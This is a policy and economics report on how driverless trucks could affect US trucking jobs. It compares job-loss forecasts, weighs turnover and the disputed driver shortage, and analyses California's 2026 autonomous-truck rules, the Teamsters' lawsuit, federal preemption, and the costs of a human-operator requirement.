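The forecasts depend most on which drivers they count as exposed to automation. Groshen and colleagues started with everyone who drives a heavy truck, while the others started with long-haul drivers, who are a minority of that group. The studies also define long-haul differently. Mohan and Vaishnav set the threshold at shipments of 150 miles, Taylor and Waschik used trucks that ranged more than 200 miles from base, and Viscelli used types of carrier instead of distances.

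Once these definitions are put on the same scale, four of the forecasts are fairly close. Under Waschik and colleagues' assumptions, about 455,000 of their original 559,000 drivers would be at risk. Mohan and Vaishnav preferred not to predict job losses, but they applied their percentages to other researchers' counts of long-haul drivers and got a range of about 30,000 to more than 500,000. The upper end is 94% of 550,000 drivers. With the lowest count they cited, 300,000, full automation would affect about 280,000.

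The forecasts range from roughly 280,000 to 520,000 jobs, but they are not independent, so their consistency is less reassuring than it looks. Waschik and colleagues took the long-haul share from the 2002 survey that Gittleman and Monaco used, and Mohan and Vaishnav took their driver counts from the three earlier studies of long-haul work. If the old survey gives the wrong long-haul share, most of the forecasts contain the same error. Waschik and colleagues also used official figures that leave out self-employed drivers, so their starting count is too low.

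The forecasts also define a job at risk differently. Viscelli counted jobs that could disappear and expected others to replace them. Gittleman and Monaco gave an upper limit. Waschik and colleagues measured the difference between two hypothetical scenarios, and Mohan and Vaishnav measured working time. None of them predicts how many truckers will be dismissed, which depends on how fast carriers automate and how many drivers leave anyway.

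### Can retirement and turnover absorb the losses?

Of the five forecasts, only the one by Waschik and colleagues models layoffs year by year. It projects none with slow or medium adoption. With fast adoption, carriers lay off long-haul drivers in five years, with about 11,000 layoffs, or 1.7% of the long-haul workforce, in the worst year. In the remaining years, more drivers leave on their own than carriers need to cut.

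This result depends on an occupational turnover rate of 10.5%, the share of truckers who retire or move to a different kind of work each year. Carriers report much higher turnover rates, which include drivers who quit one carrier to join another. Burks and colleagues calculated that annual turnover at large truckload carriers averaged 92.7% between 1996 and early 2023, compared with 15% in private fleets and 11.8% among linehaul drivers at less-than-truckload carriers.

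The difference between leaving a carrier and leaving trucking matters a great deal once more than a few companies automate. Suppose a carrier has 1,000 drivers and the 2026 average turnover for for-hire carriers, 44.2%. About 442 drivers leave in a year, but at the rate drivers leave the occupation, only about 105 of them leave trucking. The other 337 or so need jobs at other carriers, and they may not find them if those carriers are also cutting drivers. So even if each carrier cuts jobs only by not replacing drivers who leave, some drivers could end up unemployed.

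Official projections support an estimate that close to 10.5% of heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of these drivers to grow by about 4% between 2024 and 2034, with roughly 240,000 openings a year. About 9,000 of those openings would come from growth. The rest, equal to a little over 10% of the workforce, would replace drivers who leave the occupation.

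Retirement probably explains less than half of that. If truckers worked for 40 years and their ages were evenly spread, 2.5% would retire each year. The share could be somewhat higher because many truckers are middle-aged, but most of those who leave must be moving to other work or leaving the labour force early. It is much harder to predict whether they would still do so in a shrinking industry than how many truckers will turn 65.

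The number of drivers who leave each year also falls as the occupation shrinks. Suppose there are 500,000 long-haul drivers, 10.5% leave each year, and automation removes 40,000 jobs a year. In the first year 52,500 drivers leave, so carriers still have to hire 12,500. By the fourth year 380,000 drivers remain and 39,900 leave, 100 fewer than the number of jobs removed. In the seventh year 260,000 remain and 27,300 leave, so carriers must lay off 12,700. Steady adoption can therefore seem harmless for years before it causes layoffs.

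The 10.5% rate could also fall, because beginners are the most likely to give up trucking and would be the first people carriers stopped hiring. Burks and colleagues cite a study of one carrier's training programme in which only 35% of new drivers completed the year of work required for free training. Some of the others may have moved to another carrier, but fewer people would almost certainly leave the occupation if the workforce had no beginners.

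Drivers also quit less often when other work is scarce. Turnover at large truckload carriers fell to 39% in early 2010, just after the recession, and was back above 100% by 2012. If automation made driving jobs hard to find, truckers would have more reason to keep the ones they had.

Waschik and colleagues' layoff forecast depends far more on how quickly drivers leave the occupation than on how quickly trucking grows. In the worst year they forecast, around 280,000 long-haul drivers remain and about 11,000 are laid off. If the rate at which drivers leave fell from 10.5% to 5%, layoffs that year would rise to more than 25,000. Halving the assumed growth rate for trucking added only about 1,000 layoffs.

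Attrition would give the least protection to linehaul drivers at less-than-truckload carriers, who have the most to lose. They seldom quit, and their work between terminals suits driverless trucks well. According to Viscelli, they tend to be older than other truckers, so some could retire before their routes are automated. But a driver of 50 who loses a union job paying well above the average would struggle to match that pay in local delivery.

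Waschik and colleagues thought displaced drivers could easily move to short-haul, since carriers have to replace about 133,500 short-haul drivers who leave the occupation each year, far more than the 11,000 displaced. This suggests there would be enough jobs overall, but it doesn't account for pay, location or competition from newcomers. Mohan and Vaishnav point out that about 40% of older truckers come from rural areas, while hub jobs would be in or near cities.

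When a carrier does not replace a driver who retires, nobody is laid off, but the person who would have taken that job has to look elsewhere. Trucking has long offered people without a degree a better-than-average wage after a few weeks' training. Any count of displaced truckers would leave out the people who lose this opportunity.

### The disputed driver shortage

The ATA, the industry's main trade body, has a different reason for thinking carriers can automate without putting people out of work. If the industry is permanently short of drivers, driverless trucks can fill jobs nobody wants. In 2019 the ATA predicted a shortage of 160,000 drivers by 2028. A shortage of that size would offset more than half of the 294,000 jobs Viscelli counted.

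Burks and Monaco challenged the claim of a driver shortage in 2019. They found that people enter and leave truck driving in response to pay, much as in other manual occupations. Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations (ATA), replied that the shortage was mostly in long-haul truckload, which evidence about all truck drivers did not address. In 2023, Burks and colleagues accepted that the problem was concentrated in long-haul truckload but attributed it to turnover.

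A forecast of a shortage also doesn't show that the shortage will last. In 2005 the consultancy Global Insight, working for the ATA, projected that demand for drivers would exceed supply by 111,000 by 2014, but only "in the absence of substantial market adjustments". Carriers complained of a shortage in 2014, but they also raised pay and attracted people from groups that had supplied few drivers before. By 2016 demand for freight had weakened and turnover had fallen.

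Something similar happened after the pandemic began. Long-distance truckload rates rose by more than 60% between May 2020 and May 2022, and employment in that part of the industry grew by 11.4% between July 2020 and August 2022. Rates then fell. The job growth is good evidence that carriers can find more drivers when freight pays enough.

J.B. Hunt's experience helps explain why carriers don't pay enough to keep their drivers. In 1997 it raised starting pay by 35% and began hiring only experienced drivers, and its turnover and crash rate both halved. But in 2002 it cut starting pay back to nearly its old level, while shifting its business towards freight that travels mostly by rail. Burks and colleagues infer that high turnover had been cheaper than higher pay. In their model, a carrier can spend on better pay, on getting drivers home more often or on training replacements, and the cheapest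 mix includes training many replacements.

J.B. Hunt is only one company, and its change of business may have mattered as much as the cost of wages. Still, the case shows that turnover depends partly on carriers' choices, which weakens the claim that driverless trucks would fill a fixed number of vacant jobs. Turnover also can't be relied on to absorb job losses, because it is highest in the long-distance truckload jobs that automation would remove and would fall as those jobs disappeared.

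Recent pay does not suggest a lasting shortage either. Heavy-truck drivers at for-hire carriers earned an average of $47,400 in 2019, according to Taylor and Waschik, and a median of $60,320 in May 2025. The increase of about 27% is close to the rise in consumer prices over the same period, though comparing an average with a median gives only a rough estimate.

### How the assumptions look in 2026

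NBER's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025) describes the understanding of the technology and industry behind the 2021 forecast as "now 5-6 years old". These slides, prepared by one of the forecast's co-authors for a conference on transport economics, add the first driverless launches and the long freight slump but do not change the job estimates. New national forecasts that use evidence from driverless operations are hard to find.

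Total employment of heavy-truck drivers has so far grown about as fast as Waschik and colleagues assumed, from about 1.85 million in 2019 to 2.06 million in 2025, or 1.8% a year. But employment at for-hire carriers, which do most of the long-haul work, barely changed, from 895,670 drivers in 2019 to 900,880 in 2025. Almost all the growth came from private fleets and other employers, whose drivers mostly work closer to home. This makes it less likely that growth in long-haul freight will protect long-haul drivers, though they have more local jobs to move into.

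The forecasts also misjudged which work is exposed to automation. Viscelli thought endpoint operation would be the worst outcome for jobs, but he expected it to come after hub-based operation and to suit only some locations. Most of the people he interviewed thought reliable automated local driving was decades away. But Aurora is already prioritizing endpoint runs. Drivers keep none of the hours on those routes, rather than 6% or 20%.

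Endpoint operation also puts at risk drivers whom the long-haul forecasts left out. Aurora's sand route for Detmar is 60 miles long, and PepsiCo's driverless routes in Phoenix are shorter still. None of these routes would count as long-haul under a threshold of 150 or 200 miles. It is too early to say how many of these jobs will be lost, but a count of long-haul jobs alone is no longer an upper limit on the number at risk. The estimate by Groshen and colleagues, which included local drivers, still looks too high for the next decade, because so much local work needs someone to handle the freight.

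In the 2021 model, self-driving technology added up to $100,000 to the price of a truck, but in 2026 it adds $125,000 to $150,000. More importantly, the model had no per-mile fee, such as the one Aurora plans to charge. Carriers would save less than the researchers assumed, which should slow adoption. Freight rates would also fall less, so the extra freight expected to restore some jobs may not appear.

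Adoption is well behind the fast scenario, in which driverless trucks make up 30.5% of the long-haul fleet, or about 219,000 trucks, seven years after they go on sale. That would be 2032, counting 2026 as the first year. Analysts expect Aurora's system to be in about 12,000 trucks in 2030, and Kodiak is aiming for 5,000 by the end of 2029. If both companies reached those numbers and each truck did the work of two drivers, the trucks would do the work of about 34,000 drivers. At the 10.5% rate, around 57,000 of the roughly 540,000 employed long-haul drivers leave the occupation in a single year. Widespread layoffs before 2030 therefore look unlikely, even if individual carriers or towns are hit hard.

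By the same figures, that would change at about 28,000 new driverless trucks a year, which would remove as many long-haul jobs as drivers now leave each year if freight did not grow. US buyers purchase about 200,000 new heavy trucks a year, according to figures that Taylor and Waschik cite, so developers would need to equip only about one in seven of them.

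## California's driverless truck rules and the Teamsters' lawsuit

Every forecast of lost driving jobs depends on governments letting trucks run with nobody on board. Texas already allows this. California banned heavy self-driving trucks from its roads for about a decade and lifted the ban in April 2026, but its next governor has promised to reverse that decision.

### From a ban to the first permits

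California allowed driverless cars and small delivery vehicles but banned those rated at 10,001 pounds or more. It was the only state with such a ban, partly because unions objected to losing jobs, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Developers took their trucks to other states, mainly Texas.

In January 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was gathering information for new rules. The Teamsters turned to the legislature, where unions had more influence than with the governor's officials. More than 100 union members joined Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry when she announced a bill to require a human driver in every self-driving semitruck, Fortune (2023) reported. The DMV would have had to report on safety and employment, after at least five years of testing, before the requirement could be lifted. The legislature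 passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, calling it unnecessary because the DMV already had the power to regulate the trucks. He vetoed a similar bill a year later.

The DMV formally proposed its rules in April 2025 and adopted them on April 28, 2026. The union's state organisation, Teamsters California, sued on August 5. Days later the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits to test heavy self-driving trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). By mid-August Kodiak had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Each truck still needs a safety driver, so the permits have added a little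 driving work without removing any.

### A million miles before commercial service

A developer needs three permits in turn. The first covers testing with a driver, which is a temporary job for a trucker. To get this permit, the developer must first test the truck on closed roads or in similar controlled conditions, show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and describe its safety case to the DMV. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of licence, watch the road and be ready to take over immediately.

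The second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and the third allows commercial service, which the DMV calls deployment. To apply for the third, a developer must have driven 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. At least 100,000 miles of each total must be in California, and the rest can come from other states if the conditions were similar and the developer files the reports California asks for.

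Before granting the third permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the truck does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define that phrase, which leaves the department a lot of discretion. The DMV can also revoke a permit, or limit the speed, number or locations of a developer's trucks. A developer that later wants to change certain conditions, such as the days its trucks operate, must drive another 250,000 test miles, most of which can be in other states.

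Aurora has already done much of this driving. By the end of June 2026, its trucks had covered millions of miles with safety drivers and nearly 440,000 driverless miles. If the DMV accepted enough of them, Aurora would need only 200,000 more miles in California. Five trucks, each driving an ordinary truck's 100,000 miles a year, could cover the supervised half in about ten weeks. At twice that rate, they could cover the driverless half in about five weeks. But nearly all of Aurora's driverless miles had an observer on board, and it is unclear whether the DMV would count them. Kodiak's driverless record will help it less because its sand trucks run largely on private roads, and only miles on public roads count.

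The DMV's reviews will add to these times, so driverless commercial service was very unlikely to start in California before 2027, even without a lawsuit. The rules also restrict the trucks' use of slow local roads and exclude several kinds of freight, including bulk liquids and household moves.

### What remote staff must do

California's rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, much as developers do. Both must meet licensing and training standards, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area because of an emergency, companies have two minutes to direct their trucks to leave or stay away.

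Detours require more knowledge of trucking. If police send a driverless truck off its planned route, a remote worker must follow their directions. If the detour is illegal for a truck of that height, length or weight, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks the route. Staff cannot choose another road using only an ordinary map app, because these often leave out low bridges and weight limits. They may use an alternative route for safety, but not to deliver the load on time.

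Former truckers would be good at this work, which could make them more valuable in a control room than people who have only driven cars. But it would not create many jobs, because detours are occasional and one person can help many trucks.

Developers must also tell the DMV what triggers a request for remote help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay on the data link. The companies that wrote to Senator Markey would not say how often their vehicles needed help, so California's regulators may learn more about remote assistance than Congress did.

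### What the Teamsters argue in court

The union filed its case in Alameda County Superior Court, mainly challenging how the DMV adopted the rules. California requires a detailed economic study, called a standardized regulatory impact assessment, for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. The study would have examined how many jobs and businesses the rules might create or eliminate. The DMV estimated the rules' cost at $5.8 million and did not prepare one.

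Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, or almost $576 million with indirect costs. The union says the DMV ignored what developers would spend on trucks, buildings, test drivers and technicians, and failed to consider the danger to other motorists. It also disputes the DMV's view that the rules would eliminate no jobs, since developers openly want to reduce the need for drivers. The union wants a judge to set the rules aside, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare that they needed the full study.

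The DMV and the state's Department of Finance, which is also a defendant, declined to comment when the union sued. Any reply from the state in court is hard to find, as is any report of a ruling by early December 2026. This account of the state's position therefore relies on its rulemaking papers and public statements. In them, the DMV defended its low estimate of costs, and its director, Steve Gordon, said the rules would improve safety and make manufacturers more accountable.

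The union's first-year estimate looks high. A new tractor with a self-driving system costs roughly $325,000 to $350,000, so $288 million would buy about 850 of them. Aurora hoped to have only 200 driverless trucks nationwide by February 2027. Even $50 million would buy about 150 trucks, and only a handful were testing in California in August 2026. Developers also spend money on depots and staff, but probably not enough to make up the difference in the first year.

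The union has a better argument if the court considers later years, when developers could be running hundreds of trucks, so the outcome may depend largely on when the rules count as fully in effect. The DMV's claim about jobs is probably right for the first year, when test trucks carry drivers, but it gives little indication of what happens once the trucks enter commercial service without them.

The union also says the DMV rushed the process. That complaint is weak, because the DMV took a year to turn its formal proposal into final rules and held three rounds of public comment and a hearing. But the DMV never prepared an economic study, so the public could not comment on one.

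### Where 200,000 and 400,000 jobs come from

The lower figure comes from the lawsuit, in which the Teamsters warn that driverless trucks could "eventually wipe out" the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California. That is roughly everyone in the state who drives a heavy truck for an employer. The figure includes drivers who deliver to restaurants, unload fuel or chain down machinery, most of whom face little risk of being replaced in the next few years. The union represents only about 250,000 Californians across several industries, so many of these drivers cannot be members.

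Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters Union Is Suing The State Over Self-Driving Trucks*, gives the higher figure of around 400,000 people who could lose their jobs. This probably includes a second group mentioned in the lawsuit. Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* quotes the lawsuit as saying that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers of trucks between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds "could also be impacted", which is a weaker claim than that they would lose their jobs. The "similarly large number" also looks too high, since there are only about 156,000 self-employed drivers of heavier trucks nationwide.

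If California had the same mix of trucking as the country, the national forecast by Waschik and colleagues would mean that about 50,000 of its employed drivers are at risk. Driverless trucks on short routes could raise that number, but the 200,000 figure is better understood as the number of truck drivers in the state than as a forecast of jobs at risk.

### What a ruling or a new governor could change

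A win for the Teamsters would probably restore the old ban for a time and stop Aurora's and Kodiak's tests, but it would not establish that every truck needs a driver. The DMV could prepare the economic study, conclude that the benefits outweigh the lost jobs, and adopt much the same rules again.

The November 2026 election may matter more than the lawsuit. Xavier Becerra won the governorship, according to *It's official* (Kuang, 2026), and takes over from Newsom in January 2027. Teamsters California (2026) said in August that Becerra had committed to reversing the heavy-truck rules if elected. Once he takes office, the state agencies that the union is suing will answer to him and could try to settle instead of defending the rules.

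Becerra cannot simply cancel a regulation, though, because the DMV would normally have to propose the change and take comments, which took a year last time. A new law could be quicker and harder to undo. The legislature has twice passed a bill requiring a human operator, and Becerra could sign a third. Developers would then have a strong reason to wait before investing in California, even if the current rules stayed in force for much of 2027.

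### Federal rules that could override California's

The federal government is moving in the opposite direction. Its rules long required the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder to set out warning triangles within ten minutes. The rule predates driverless trucks, but it gave developers a legal reason to keep a person on board. In late 2024 the federal truck safety agency, FMCSA, refused a request from Waymo and Aurora to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. An exemption granted in October 2026 now lets beacons replace the triangles.

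The Department of Transportation also has a plan to move automated vehicles from limited service to wider use, as Garner-Bunch reported in October 2026. The plan does not cancel California's rules, and the department still has to write most of the regulations the plan describes.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would set national safety standards for autonomous vehicles, according to Cannon. Those standards could override state requirements on the same subjects, possibly including some of California's demands for test miles and evidence. Covington thinks existing federal law may already override some of the state's design requirements, such as a light showing that the software is driving.

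A state rule about who must be on board is harder for a federal vehicle standard to override, because states have traditionally licensed drivers and decided how people may use their roads. The 2025 House bill that would lift the hours-of-service rules for trucks with no driver comes closer to conflicting directly with such a rule. If Congress clearly allowed trucks to carry interstate freight with no one on board, California could hardly require a driver in a truck arriving from Arizona, though it might still be able to require one for a load going from the port of Oakland to Fresno. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

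### Would a person on board make the trucks safer?

The Teamsters' public case is mostly about safety. Peter Finn, who co-chairs the union's California organisation, points to problems with Waymo's robotaxis and says that trucks can be up to 16 times heavier. A truck of that weight at 65 miles an hour has about 55 times the kinetic energy of a robotaxi at 35, so a mistake that would only dent a parked car in San Francisco could kill several people on an interstate.

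But the robotaxi incidents are weak evidence that a person should ride in every truck, because they happened in different vehicles, mostly on city streets, and some involved a vehicle stopping in the wrong place. Waymo's own studies also show that its vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The union cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported a human operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle, but this doesn't show that an operator would prevent crashes.

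How much a safety driver helps depends on the kind of failure. Someone in the cab could notice smoke from a wheel, hear the load shift, or talk to police after a breakdown. Someone who has been watching reliable software for four hours is much less likely to react in time when it fails to detect a stopped car. Airline pilots' attention wandered during automated flight, and truckers usually have less time to recover. A safety driver is most useful early on, when the software makes mistakes often enough to keep them alert.

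Developers cannot yet show that their trucks are safer without a driver. Ordinary heavy trucks have about one fatal crash every 57 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to travel about 171 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take two hundred trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, more than four years. California's million test miles can reveal common faults but are far too few to show whether driverless trucks have fewer fatal crashes.

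Hard braking, stalled trucks and less serious crashes happen more often than serious crashes, so they can provide evidence sooner. The California rules require developers to report many of these events. Regulators could use the reports to allow more driverless trucks only as the trucks' record improves. This is a reasonable alternative to permanently requiring a human operator, but it depends on the DMV using its power to limit fleets.

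### Drivers' health and the hiring problem

Supporters of driverless trucks argue that truck driving harms drivers. Truck drivers are roughly seven times as likely to die from injuries at work as the average American worker, mostly in road crashes. A federal survey in 2010 found that about 69% of long-haul drivers were obese, more than twice the share among all workers. Long hours of sitting, irregular sleep and poor food on the road probably contribute, though some drivers may have been unhealthy before they took the job.

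Many of these risks would remain under a human-operator rule, since the supervisor would still spend the day in the cab. But drivers who lose their jobs to automation will be healthier only if their next job is better. Studies of workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs have found higher death rates for years afterwards, so the health argument for driverless trucks is strongest for young people who never enter long-haul trucking and for drivers who move to decent local work.

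William Hall, who owns a container-hauling company at the Port of Oakland, supports driverless trucks because drivers are hard to find, keep and protect from accidents (ABC7 News' *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*). His difficulty may be real, but national evidence suggests that better pay could solve much of it. The R Street Institute's opinion piece *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union obstructionist and says it used to adapt to new technology. The union did go through the switch from horses to motor trucks, but each motor truck still needed a driver.

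### What a human-operator rule does to the business case

The cost model used earlier for Hirschbach shows why developers oppose a human-operator rule. An ordinary truck costs about $2.34 a mile. The table adds the cost of a supervisor, who earns an ordinary driver's annual pay and benefits, to the cost of an automated truck at Aurora's minimum target fee of 85 cents a mile. The last column gives the highest fee at which the automated truck would cost no more than an ordinary one.

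| On board | Miles a year | Cost per mile | Highest workable fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200,000 | $1.90 | $1.29 |
| One supervisor, highway hours count as work | 100,000 | $3.19 | $0 |
| Two supervisors, working in turn | 200,000 | $2.93 | $0.26 |
| One supervisor, who may rest on the highway | 200,000 | $2.41 | $0.77 |

If the supervisor's highway hours count as work, the carrier pays for both a driver and the software and gets no extra miles. With two supervisors, the truck can keep moving, but the carrier is still 59 cents a mile worse off than with an ordinary truck. In either case, the carrier would keep its ordinary trucks, perhaps with a cheap Level 2 system.

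Putting a supervisor on board comes close to being affordable only if that person may rest while the truck drives itself. The truck then costs about 8 cents a mile more than an ordinary one, and savings on fuel and insurance could close that gap. But Viscelli feared this kind of job, in which one person lives in the truck for weeks and replaces two drivers. A law that required a person on board without limiting that person's hours could therefore eliminate many drivers' jobs and make the remaining jobs worse.

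With the hours limits in place, the rule would protect jobs mainly by keeping Level 4 trucks out of California, and it would create few supervisors. Shippers would miss out on cheaper freight, though the saving would probably be modest, at 6 to 26 cents a mile with endpoint operation in the Hirschbach example.

Even if California banned driverless trucks, they could still replace drivers on most of the route from Texas. A driverless truck could leave its trailer at a yard in Arizona, where a driver from California would collect it. Interstate 10 enters California about 225 miles from Los Angeles, so a round trip from the city would take just over eight hours at 55 miles an hour, and the driver could sleep at home. Drivers who now take loads all the way from Texas would lose most of that work.

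A temporary rule could give drivers time to adjust. If 10.5% of truckers leave the occupation each year, about 43% of today's drivers would be gone after five years, many of them by choice. That helps only if carriers recruit fewer beginners. If they replaced everyone who left, just as many people would be at risk when the rule ended, and some would have paid for training only a year or two earlier. The 2023 bill would have guaranteed several years with a person on board, but it set no end date that a new driver could plan around.
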